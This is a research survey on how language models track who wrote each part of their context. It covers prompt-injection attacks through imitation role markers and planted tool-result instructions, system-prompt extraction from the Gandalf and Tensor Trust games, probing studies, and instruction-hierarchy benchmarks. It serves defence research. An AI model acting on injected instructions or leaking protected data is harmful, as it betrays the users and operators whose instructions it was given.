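| Six other kinds of imitation | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

The original model got every misleading case wrong, which is much worse than guessing. Each copy learned to resist the kind of cue it was trained on, including versions of that cue it had not seen. Training on misleading content helped a little against some imitation markers, but not against imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training on imitation markers did not help against misleading content.

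A model that had learned the reliable procedure would get every row right. The copy trained on imitation markers was never fooled by an imitation, but it misattributed every case of misleading content. It had probably learned to ignore text that looks like a marker without learning to rely on genuine markers.

Nobody trained a third copy on both kinds of cue, though such a copy might have done well on all four tests. Edelman and colleagues accept that this training could solve the problem in future models, but they consider it a fragile solution, because good scores on known tricks don't show that a model has learned a rule that will hold up against new ones. Their evidence comes from a single model that answered questions about sources, so it doesn't show how well resistance to these tricks carries over to tasks where a model has to act.

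### How much a genuine marker counts

The toy model treated imitation markers like genuine ones, but some real models don't. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared attacks in which identical characters reached the model either as special tokens or as ordinary text. On three of four open-weight model families, the attacks succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points less often when the markers were ordinary text. The difference was at most 8 points on Qwen3-8B, which responded mainly to how the markers looked. They also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, and in all three, tuning strengthened the preference for genuine markers.

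The three families behave as if the formula's η were between 0 and 1. They give a genuine marker more weight than an imitation, but the imitation still has some effect.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Averaged over five models, text that looked like a message boundary raised the success rate of an injected instruction by 30.4 percentage points, and making the marker genuine added only 7.1. The attack was already succeeding 92.8% of the time, so there was little room for a further rise. When the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data, the genuine token mattered far more on some models. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing it cut the success rate from 98.3% to 50.0%. How much a model relies on genuine markers therefore depends on what other cues in the context indicate whom to follow.

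### Task type and position

Models can also use cues other than content and imitation markers in place of the role label. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found two such shortcuts in models deliberately trained to keep system and user messages apart.

They first checked whether training on examples of the instruction hierarchy makes a model more sensitive to roles. They gave GPT-3.5 system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for specific investment advice. They then added an instruction to disregard this rule, placing it in either the user's message or the system message. A model that distinguishes the roles should refuse when the instruction is in the user's message and be more willing to comply when it is in the system message. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message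 and 74% when it was in the system message. After the training, these rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The model had become safer against users, but it had apparently learned to resist instructions to disregard the rule regardless of which message contained them.

Training examples usually put the hostile instruction in the user's message, so a model can succeed by recognizing hostile instructions without using their roles to tell messages apart. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples and included attacks only in the tests. In one training example, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question, not answer it.

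The trained model resisted many of the attacks, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in harmless examples, its answers hardly changed. It was following whichever text resembled the system-message tasks from its training. Adding swapped examples to the training data, in which the model had to follow the new system message, made it resist many more attacks.

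This improved model had a different weakness. In one test, the system message told it to check the user's text for a password, and the user's message tried to make it say something else. The model passed every time when the instruction to check came first, but its accuracy fell below 50% when the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before that instruction. In their other tests, general sentences had much less effect when they came after the main instruction.

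The meaning of the added sentences could have affected the result, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting empty filler and changing only the tokens' position numbers. The model again became less likely to follow the system's instruction the further that instruction was from the start. It seemed to give authority to the opening words and treat everything later, including the rest of the system message, as roughly equal. For an assistant like Ruth's, the operator's instructions could lose authority simply because background about the company comes first.

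### Marking the source on every token

Adding training examples with longer system messages reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues expected the model to find another shortcut, so they looked for a way to make the true boundary easier to detect. A transformer receives a position number with every token. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, leaves a gap in these numbers between the system message and the user message. If the last system token is number 7, the first user token would normally be number 8, but with a gap of 512 it becomes number 520. The order within each message stays the same, so the model can still read the messages normally.

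The next table shows the percentage of attacks the models resisted. The attacks come from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, in which players try to get past a model's instructions. "Standard" and "Gap" refer to training on the first set of examples, without the swapped ones.

| Attacks | Llama, untrained | Llama, standard | Llama, gap | Llama, standard with swapped examples | Gemma, standard | Gemma, gap |
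|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summaries | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf, overrides | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Tensor Trust, revealing the system message | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 | 70 | 92 |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped most with attempts to extract the system message and little with attempts to gain access. On Llama, swapped examples helped more than the gap did. The gap's main advantage appeared when the researchers combined the two. When general sentences came before the main instruction, models trained with the gap did better on every set of attacks than models trained without it, even those whose training data had contained such sentences. On ordinary password checks, the gap barely lowered Llama's accuracy, which was 96% or 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

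Wang and colleagues also tried training the model's representation of the markers, but this made little difference. Markers occur only at the edges of a message, while the gap in position numbers affects every user token. A document can't imitate the gap, because the software assigns the numbers. In principle, the method should therefore work even when a document contains imitation markers, but Edelman and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues did not test this. The method has been tried only with two roles and on small models from 2024.

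Other methods mark the source on each token more directly. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector that represents each data token, so the same word enters the model in different forms depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. The researchers placed an unrelated instruction in either the instructions or the data and checked whether the model followed it only when it was in the instructions. Scores on this test rose by 12.3 to 44.1 points over standard models, although the training data contained no attacks. An older method, which adds a learned vector to each data token, brought no consistent improvement. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) supplies each token's rank in the instruction hierarchy again at every layer, so the model doesn't have to preserve it from the input onwards.

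## What models represent internally about the source of text

Rotated vectors and gaps in position numbers change a model's input. To find out whether the model still tracks the source in deeper layers, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token. In the earliest layers, these mostly reflect the token itself. Later layers add information from the preceding text. By the middle of the model, the activations for "cancel" in Tom's email could also contain information about who gave the order, which message it arrived in and what Ruth asked for.

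### Linear probes

A token has thousands of activations at each layer, far too many to interpret by eye. Researchers therefore train a linear probe, a simple classifier that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines by one formula. For a token with activations *h*,

> scores = W·h + b

The researchers fit the probe's weights *W* and constants *b* to labeled examples and leave the language model unchanged. The probe scores each possible answer by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the activations. It then converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A classifier this simple can't do much computation of its own, so if it is accurate, the activations must already contain the information in an accessible form.

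*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes as tests of what information is present in a model's activations. The model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the right answer. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a probe predicted which of an agent's tool calls depended on an earlier one, with an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier that used only the calls' positions, tool names and shared words, without the model's activations, reached 0.830, so most of the probe's performance could be matched from the text alone.

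### The same passage under five labels

This problem is severe for message roles because text under a user label in ordinary conversations also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on those conversations could learn to recognise style alone. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues trained their role probes on 250 web passages of 1,024 tokens, placing each passage under all five labels. They used only the activations for the passage, not those for the label.

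A probe could also have relied on a passage's position to identify its label. Many models write their reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the reply comes later in the context than the reasoning. To control for this, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning block before each assistant passage, and a matching amount before the passages with other labels. They trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly report results from the middle layers. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

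They first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tested the conversation with the correct role labels, with no labels, and with all the text inside a single user label. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that the probes gave to each piece of text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct labels | No labels | User label around everything |
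|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| User | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Assistant | 96 | 92 | 92 |

The probe had learned only how labels affect activations, yet removing every label barely changed its results. When the reasoning was inside a user message, the probe gave it an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

One chat about tomatoes could be a special case, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations. Each model rewrote all the assistant's replies in its own style. The researchers then labeled each whole conversation as tool output, as if an agent had fetched it from a web page.

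| Model | User text, correct label: read as user | User text, tool label: read as user | User text, tool label: read as tool output | Assistant text, tool label: read as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 | 90.4 |

In all four models, text that sounded like a user's still scored 76% to 88% as user text even when it had the wrong label. The pattern was similar at other layers.

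These conversations differ in content as well as style. The researchers isolated style better by inserting imitation reasoning into user messages. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations scored 79% as reasoning, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. When another model rewrote the imitations in ordinary language but kept the argument, the reasoning score fell to 29% and the user score rose to 63%. The label and the argument were the same in both versions, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. The reasoning score also started low and rose as the imitation went on.

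A plain statement about where text comes from can also change how a model represents its source. Ye and colleagues put the same command into web pages with 212 different framings. Only 24% of the framings presented the command as coming from a user, but all of those in the top 5% by user score did so.

### How label and style combine

Ye and colleagues conclude that labels and style affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. If a user label adds 2 to the probe's score for "user" and every other score is 0, the probe gives "user" a probability of 65% on neutral web text and each of the other four roles 9%. If typical reasoning style adds 5 to the score for "reasoning", then under the same user label the probe gives "reasoning" 93% and "user" 5%. The probe was right about all the neutral text because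 the style of that text didn't raise the score of any other role.

In this example, the label still adds 2 to the score, but style outweighs it. Similarly, in the real results, moving user text from a user label to a tool label raised its tool output score in all four models, from 0–5% to 9–20%. Ye and colleagues write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations, but their data support the weaker claim that the label has a small effect on the feature the probe measures. Other parts of the activations may preserve the label better. The probe's training data also included no examples where label and style conflicted, so its percentages don't measure how confident the model is.

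In three of the four model families that Zhan and colleagues tested, genuine markers gave an injected command more authority than the same characters written as ordinary text. A rule that style always overrides markers can't explain this result either.

Some independent evidence supports the claim that label and style share a feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined one internal feature of a model that, in chats, was most active at the end of the header that opens an assistant message. Among web documents, it responded most to explanatory and instructional text, which the researchers thought resembled ChatGPT's usual tone. They did not use a probe or role labels to select the feature. But the header comes before the reply, so the feature may track what kind of text should come next more than who wrote a text.

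### Position and system messages

For the system role, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed all labels from 200 conversations and shuffled the turns so that no kind of content was always at the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the first tokens scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily after that. When the researchers inserted the model's standard system message, correctly labeled, at token 100, it scored only about 5%, less than unlabeled chat at the start of the context.

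The probe could not have used position to tell the labels apart during training, because the passages occupied the same positions under every label. The association with position must therefore come from the language model, whose training data probably had system messages almost exclusively at the start of a context. This association would also explain why the fine-tuned models in *The Illusion of Role Separation* gave the most authority to the opening words.

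This result comes from one model, and Ye and colleagues warn that companies train models on system messages in very different ways. A model trained on many mid-conversation system messages might not show the same decline.

### Instructions and data

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Readable Before Actionable*. They trained probes to tell whether a command in the context was an instruction to carry out or data to process. Their prompts included "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76", each with and without quotation marks around the calculation. The 1,440 prompts combined 60 commands, six sets of paraphrases, two roles and two formats.

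The strictest test reversed the link between role and format between training and testing. For example, a probe might be trained on prompts where quotation marks usually appeared with data, then tested on prompts where they usually appeared with instructions. A probe that relied on quotation marks would fail. The table shows the AUROC of probes on two models, and of a classifier that used seven surface features, including length, position and punctuation, instead of activations.

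| What was new in the test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| The set of paraphrases | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| The link between role and format | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |

So these models distinguish instructions from data quite well, even when the format is misleading. This is compatible with role confusion because the two groups of researchers were measuring different things. Every prompt in this experiment was a user message, so the message label never changed. What changed was the command's role in the task. The order in Tom's email shows the difference:

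| How "cancel Thursday's delivery" reaches the assistant | Message label | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth types it as a request | User | Instruction |
| Ruth pastes in Tom's email and asks for a summary | User | Data |
| The mail tool returns Tom's email | Tool output | Data |

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model distinguishes a typed request from a pasted email. Ye and colleagues tested whether it distinguishes a user message from tool output with the same wording. A model could identify Ruth's request for a summary of the email and still represent an informal line from the email as if she had written it.

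Ye and colleagues took their readings from the tokens of the text in question, while Yu and colleagues took theirs from the last token before the model responds. By then, the model's activations may already encode whether it will calculate or summarise, so the probe could be detecting the planned response rather than a property of the command. The surface classifier doesn't rule this out, since it had no information about what "execute" and "summarize" mean.

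A model can also violate the instruction hierarchy by following a lower-ranking message, even when a probe can accurately read a signal about the conflict from the model's internal representations. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of its conflicts with the user.

### Near-perfect accuracy at layer 0

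High probe accuracy may only reflect the formatting around each source. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained probes on four open-weight models to tell whether text came from the system, the user, a retrieved document or the agent's memory. The probes were right 97.5% to 100% of the time. But on two of the models, a probe could already separate system text from everything else perfectly at layer 0, where the model has hardly begun to process the context, so the probe was probably recognising formatting. When Leong removed the role markers and other delimiters, accuracy fell to chance. In a related test, even nonsense metadata separated the classes almost perfectly.

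Ye and colleagues also removed the labels, and their readings barely changed. Their results probably differ from Leong's because their conversations still had the typical style of users, reasoning and replies. The chance-level accuracy in Leong's test suggests that his texts contained no such clues once the formatting was gone.

Leong then ran a stricter experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. It presented the same instructions as coming either from the user or from retrieved text, and either held formatting, quotation marks and position constant or balanced them. Only the phrase that named the source differed, and it could be in the first or the third person. Within each grammatical form, the probes were 95% to 100% accurate on Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Three checks made this result hard to interpret:

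- The probes could separate two phrasings for the same source, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", just as well as two different sources.
- Probes trained on one grammatical form and tested on the other scored between 33% and 54%, where guessing gets 50%.
- Accuracy at layer 0 was 58% on Qwen and 83% on Llama, above the limit at which Leong had committed to stopping the analysis.

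The probes had evidently learned to recognise particular phrases. Leong concludes only that this experiment gives no evidence of a general representation of where text comes from, not that the models lack one.

The same checks apply to the other probes. High accuracy on the identical passages that Ye and colleagues used shows only that a label affects how the model represents the text after it. Their probes also worked on conversations, including ones without labels, which is more informative. The probes trained by Yu and colleagues worked on sets of paraphrases held out from training, a test similar to one that Leong's probes failed. A model may therefore represent what it should do with a command more generally than it represents who the command came from, but this is only a guess because the experiments used different models and prompts.

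### Flagging a mismatch

The software that assembles a context always has a record of each message's true role. If a probe shows that the model has assigned some of the text to a different role, the software can raise an alarm before the model acts. Ye and colleagues suggested this use without testing it, and Edelman and colleagues tested it on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B.

The researchers trained their probes on conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens. The markers and role names were real, but the content had no style or meaning. For each token, the probe used the activations from all layers together to predict whether the token was in a tool result. To check a real tool result, the researchers took the highest score of any token in it, so that an attacker couldn't hide a short injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

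A probe trained on true roles can detect a model's mistakes because its training conversations contained no imitation markers or misleading style, so it learned to rely on whatever the model computes about roles. If it had learned to identify the true role under all conditions, it would classify every token of a web page as tool output and never reveal a mistake. When an injection causes the model to misidentify a role, the probe makes the same error, and its output conflicts with the known label. In one example, the researchers replaced an injection's imitation markers with genuine ones, which turned the invented user into a real one. The probe identified the user and assistant parts in both versions.

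The probes separated harmless tool results from injections almost perfectly. On both models, they caught more than 99% of the injections without a single false alarm. The harmless examples came from 128 runs in AgentDojo, 1,516 in the researchers' own testbed and 512 other agent conversations. The alternatives did worse at low false alarm rates:

- **Probes built like those of Ye and colleagues.** The researchers tried 128 versions on Gemma and 136 on Qwen and kept the best for each.
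- **Classifiers trained on real injections.** These had seen examples of what they were supposed to find, while the role probes had seen none.
- **Asking the model.** On 1,000 injected conversations, both models attributed part of the tool result to the wrong source every time, which gave the injection away. When the injection also contained a false instruction about how to answer, this method caught 25% of cases on Qwen and none on Gemma. The role probe still caught all of them.

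Edelman and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier probes to training on whole conversations instead of single messages. That seems plausible, because a probe trained on single messages never has to detect where one speaker stops and another starts.

The 99% figure covers only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, so it doesn't apply to injections in general. The probe also can't catch a command that persuades the model without appearing to come from someone else. Suppose Tom's email openly says that the assistant should forward Ruth's calendar, and the assistant complies. If the assistant correctly represented the line as part of the email, there would be no mismatch to detect. The probe might also raise a false alarm on harmless text, such as an old chat between Ruth and the assistant that Tom pastes into his email.

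A detector only has to separate the cases, so it would still be useful if it relied partly on formatting. Leong's warning matters more if one takes the detector's success as proof that models have a general concept of who is speaking.

### How models link characters to beliefs

Five message roles aren't enough for a model to work out that Anil, and not Tom, thinks Mrs Hale has the wrong week. To do that, it has to link particular people to particular claims. Researchers call this binding and have studied it mostly in short invented stories.

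Feng and Steinhardt (*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, 2023) studied how a model that reads about a green square and a blue circle keeps the colors with the right shapes. They found that it adds a matching vector, a binding ID, to the activations of each shape and its color. They confirmed this by changing the vectors and observing the effect on the model's answers, and they found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families. Models had more difficulty telling two binding IDs apart when the vectors were closer together. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) showed that part of the activations encodes the order in which items appear, and that changing this part changes which items the model links.

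Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses this order to answer questions about belief. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B appears to work in four steps:

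1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the place where their marks are stored together, and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It looks back again for the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

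Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. To test this account, they ran the model on another story, in which the answer was the first drink, tea, and copied the activations at the end of that prompt into the run about Bob and Carla. If those activations already contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". When the activations came from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in Bob and Carla's story but not the right answer to either prompt. The copied activations must have represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was given. When the activations came from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the other run had already retrieved the word by then.

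When the story says that one character can see the other, the model creates another mark for that relation. It uses this mark to retrieve what the observed character did and update its representation of what the observer believes. The same mechanism appears in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. Each experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how models succeed in very simple cases. The stories contain no quotations, and nobody in them reports what anyone else said.

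### Do roles and characters share machinery?

No published study appears to have tested whether models use lookbacks, or binding IDs of any kind, to keep track of message roles. The two-layer transformer that Edelman and colleagues designed by hand does resemble a lookback, since it stores a record at one token and later uses that record to find the answer. They compare this to an induction circuit, a well-known mechanism that models use to continue repeated patterns. But Prakash and colleagues argue that lookbacks differ fundamentally from induction, because a lookback copies the same information to two places, the one that holds the answer and the one that will need it.

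The closest evidence that chat and fiction share representations is about emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion from its activations. The same vectors were active in chats, such as the sadness vector when a user wrote about a dog's death. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model also represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. The representations for the present speaker overlap with those from third-person stories.

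That suggests a model reuses what it has learned about characters to represent the people in a chat. But representing that someone is sad is different from representing who wrote a sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion matters at the current token, rather than following any one person through a text. The model has to attend to earlier tokens to determine who felt what.

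*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares chat and fiction by representing the default assistant and a range of character types as vectors in one space. Those vectors describe which character the model is playing when it writes, so they can't show how it identifies the sender of a message it reads.

Researchers could test this more directly by finding and disabling the components that link Carla to her cup in a story, then asking the model who sent each message in a chat. If the model started to confuse the user with the tool, tracking characters and tracking senders would rely on shared components. If it could no longer link Carla to her cup but still identified the senders correctly, the two abilities would be at least partly separate, and we could infer little from a model's skill with fictional characters about how it tracks message roles.

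## When a command or role in a document is taken up

A model can correctly identify who wrote a command and still be wrong about whether to carry it out, because the command's authority also depends on what the user has asked for. If a user, Ruth, asks for a summary of Tom's email, the assistant should only report his requests. If she tells it to do whatever Tom asks, the email still arrives as tool output, but she has given his requests some of her authority, within the operator's limits.

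Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the task into three stages: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which of them prevail, and acting on that decision. They gave three models conversations in which a user's request conflicted with an earlier system instruction, and used the models' written reasoning to find the first stage that went wrong. When the request came directly after the system instruction, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on tasks such as keeping to a word count came at the second stage. With four or eight unrelated exchanges in between, it increasingly failed at the first stage, because its reasoning left out or misstated the system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks came mostly at the third stage. In one example, the model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in a pseudocode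 version of its instructions.

These stages don't quite separate attribution from authority, because the second stage includes both models that name the wrong source and models that name the right source but rank it wrongly. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what a model computes. After finding that the automatic check for recognition had mostly matched negated phrases, Leong withdrew an earlier claim that models recognize forged authority and obey it anyway.

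### Position, role and label

A system message usually differs from a tool result in its position, its message role and any words that name its source. If a model ignores a system message, any of the three could be the reason. *Position, Role or Label?* introduces WhoWins, a benchmark that keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and varies how it reaches the model. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session each specify a different style for the field names in a data file. The operator's instruction and the configuration file are both in the system message. A program checks which instruction the reply followed.

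The researchers collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. The table shows the range across each family's configurations, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| Comparison | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
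| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |
| Change when the operator's line is in the system message, not in labeled user text (points) | −6 to −49 | −9 to −30 | −11 to −14 |

The lines in the first two rows were a user's instruction and a saved note. Both arrived in the user role, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't rank one above the other. Putting them in separate messages still made a large difference. When both lines were in one message, the model usually followed the first one in every configuration. When each had its own message, the model usually followed the later one in 16 of the 26 configurations. Several older benchmarks put both conflicting instructions in one message, so their results may not apply to an agent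 that reads its instructions and documents in separate messages.

An agent usually fetches a document after its user has made a request, so a preference for later messages favors commands in documents. When WhoWins put the user's line against a tool result's line, in both orders, the user's line won 69% of the time on gpt-oss-120b and 53% on Qwen3-14B without reasoning. On Qwen3.5-27B, it won 76% of the time without reasoning and 66% with it. Qwen3.5-27B made no mistakes when Edelman and colleagues asked it which messages in ordinary conversations were tool results. The two studies used different prompts, and WhoWins didn't ask its models about sources, but together the results suggest that a model can identify tool results reliably and still often follow one over its user's message.

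The last row of the table covers only tasks in which the model calls a tool or writes a file. In all 26 configurations, the operator's policy won less often in these tasks as a genuine system message than as a user message that merely named the operator as its source. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer turn. The genuine policy therefore sits beside a block of technical text, while the labeled copy comes after it. In tasks about output format, which offer the model no such tools, no configuration showed the drop.

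Sending the operator's policy in the developer role could make gpt-oss much more likely to follow it. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it 88% of the time as a genuine developer message (the equivalent of a system message on these models) and 54% to 63% of the time as labeled user text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank these roles, which may explain why it was the only family to favor an operator's line sent first. That advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because the table leaves out replies in which gpt-oss took no action. With those replies included, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's line 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%, compared with about 30% for the largest Qwen 3.5 model. Surrounding the bare instructions with realistic text lowered the gpt-oss figures by a further 15 to 30 points.

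Whichever instruction the models followed, they rarely mentioned the conflict. A search for typical phrases found a warning or hedge in at most 2.9% of replies. If a model didn't follow the user's instruction, the user would usually have to notice that from the result.

### Stating a source's authority

In WhoWins, the label names a source and the model has to infer what that source may decide. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead included a policy in the prompt specifying which sources may determine the agent's action. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. They then added one statement and marked its source as trusted or untrusted, leaving everything else unchanged. Some statements supported the correct action, while others competed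 with it, such as an instruction to cancel an order that the customer wanted to exchange.

Changing the marker altered the action in 5.4% of the pairs with a competing statement and in 1.7% of those with a supporting one. These figures don't measure safety, because a model that always ignored competing statements and one that always obeyed them would both score zero. Relabeling a competing statement from trusted to untrusted more often corrected an error (4.0% of pairs) than caused one (1.2%), so the models did make some use of the marker.

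Error rates show how much influence an untrusted statement kept. The table gives the percentage of wrong actions.

| Model | No added statement | Competing, marked trusted | Competing, marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5 | 31.7 | 28.1 |
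| All five | 6.7 | 12.2 | 9.5 |

Llama discounted most statements from untrusted sources. Qwen3-30B made almost as many errors with untrusted statements as with trusted ones, although the prompt specified which sources to trust.

Liao and colleagues also measured each model's support for the correct action before it answered, using log-odds, or log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. A competing statement lowered this score by an average of 2.08 when marked trusted and 1.10 when marked untrusted. If the correct action were a single token with a probability of 90%, these drops would lower it to 53% and 75%, respectively. The untrusted marker therefore removed about half of the statement's effect. Most of the remaining effect did not change the final action because the correct action was still the most likely.

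Valid evidence can hide this influence, so that unauthorized material seems to cause an error only once the evidence is removed. In one task, the current user authorizes two bags and an outdated preference is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the user's authorization, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. The researchers chose tasks that contained conflicting material, so the rate in ordinary use could be different. The source was also only a phrase in the prompt, so the tasks don't test whether a model gives a genuine tool result its proper authority.

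The policy helped some models more than others. When a case included an untrusted competing statement, the models made errors 14.9% of the time without the policy and 9.5% with it. Most of this gain came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. DeepSeek did no better with the policy.

### Hierarchy benchmarks on leading models

Leading commercial models do better on simple conflicts. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In others, a tool result contains an instruction that would change the answer or trigger an action the user never requested. The model passes if it follows the higher-ranking requirement. The table shows pass rates for some of the models, averaged so that each category of requirement counts equally.

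| Model | System over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok 4.20 held to its system message almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 but followed far more instructions in tool results. So a model that maintains one boundary in the hierarchy doesn't necessarily maintain the next. Some of Grok's weakness came from lacking a warning that tool results are untrusted. Its score rose from 31.0% with no warning in the system message to 88.9% with a detailed one. Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5% with or without the same warning.

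The models' resistance also depended on what the planted instruction asked for. They resisted instructions in tool results 80.3% of the time when private information was at risk, but only 49.8% of the time when the instructions tried to change the form of the answer, for example by asking for a reply in another language. The models may treat a change of language as harmless, or training may have concentrated on leaks and unauthorized actions. Either way, a model that refuses a document's instruction to forward a file may not have learned to disregard instructions in documents generally.

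Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score on a fixed set of instructions built from templates. A model passes if it resists the planted instruction, even if it doesn't finish the user's task.

Conflicts among many sources are much harder, even when every instruction is labeled with its rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts instructions with up to 12 numbered privilege levels in a single message. The model should follow the highest-ranking instruction in each conflict and doesn't have to work out who wrote it. Leading models completed only about 40% of the 853 tasks, and changing how the prompt expressed the ranks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

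The 40% pass rate understates how often models follow individual instructions. A model passes only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and a coding task has six of these on average. A model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 40% of such tasks. Tracking a dozen rules at once is also part of the difficulty, and would be hard even if none conflicted.

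### The same request from the user

An attack success rate shows how well a model ranks its sources only when compared with how often the model does the same tasks for its user. Edelman and colleagues made this comparison for six models, using the hostile tasks from the workspace part of AgentDojo. The injected version of each task came in a tool result that imitated a user's message. They divided one success rate by the other:

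> ratio = share carried out when injected / share carried out when the user asks

A ratio of 0% means the model never acted on injected requests, and 100% means it acted on them as often as on its user's requests.

| Model | User asks (%) | Injected (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 93 |
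| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 104 |

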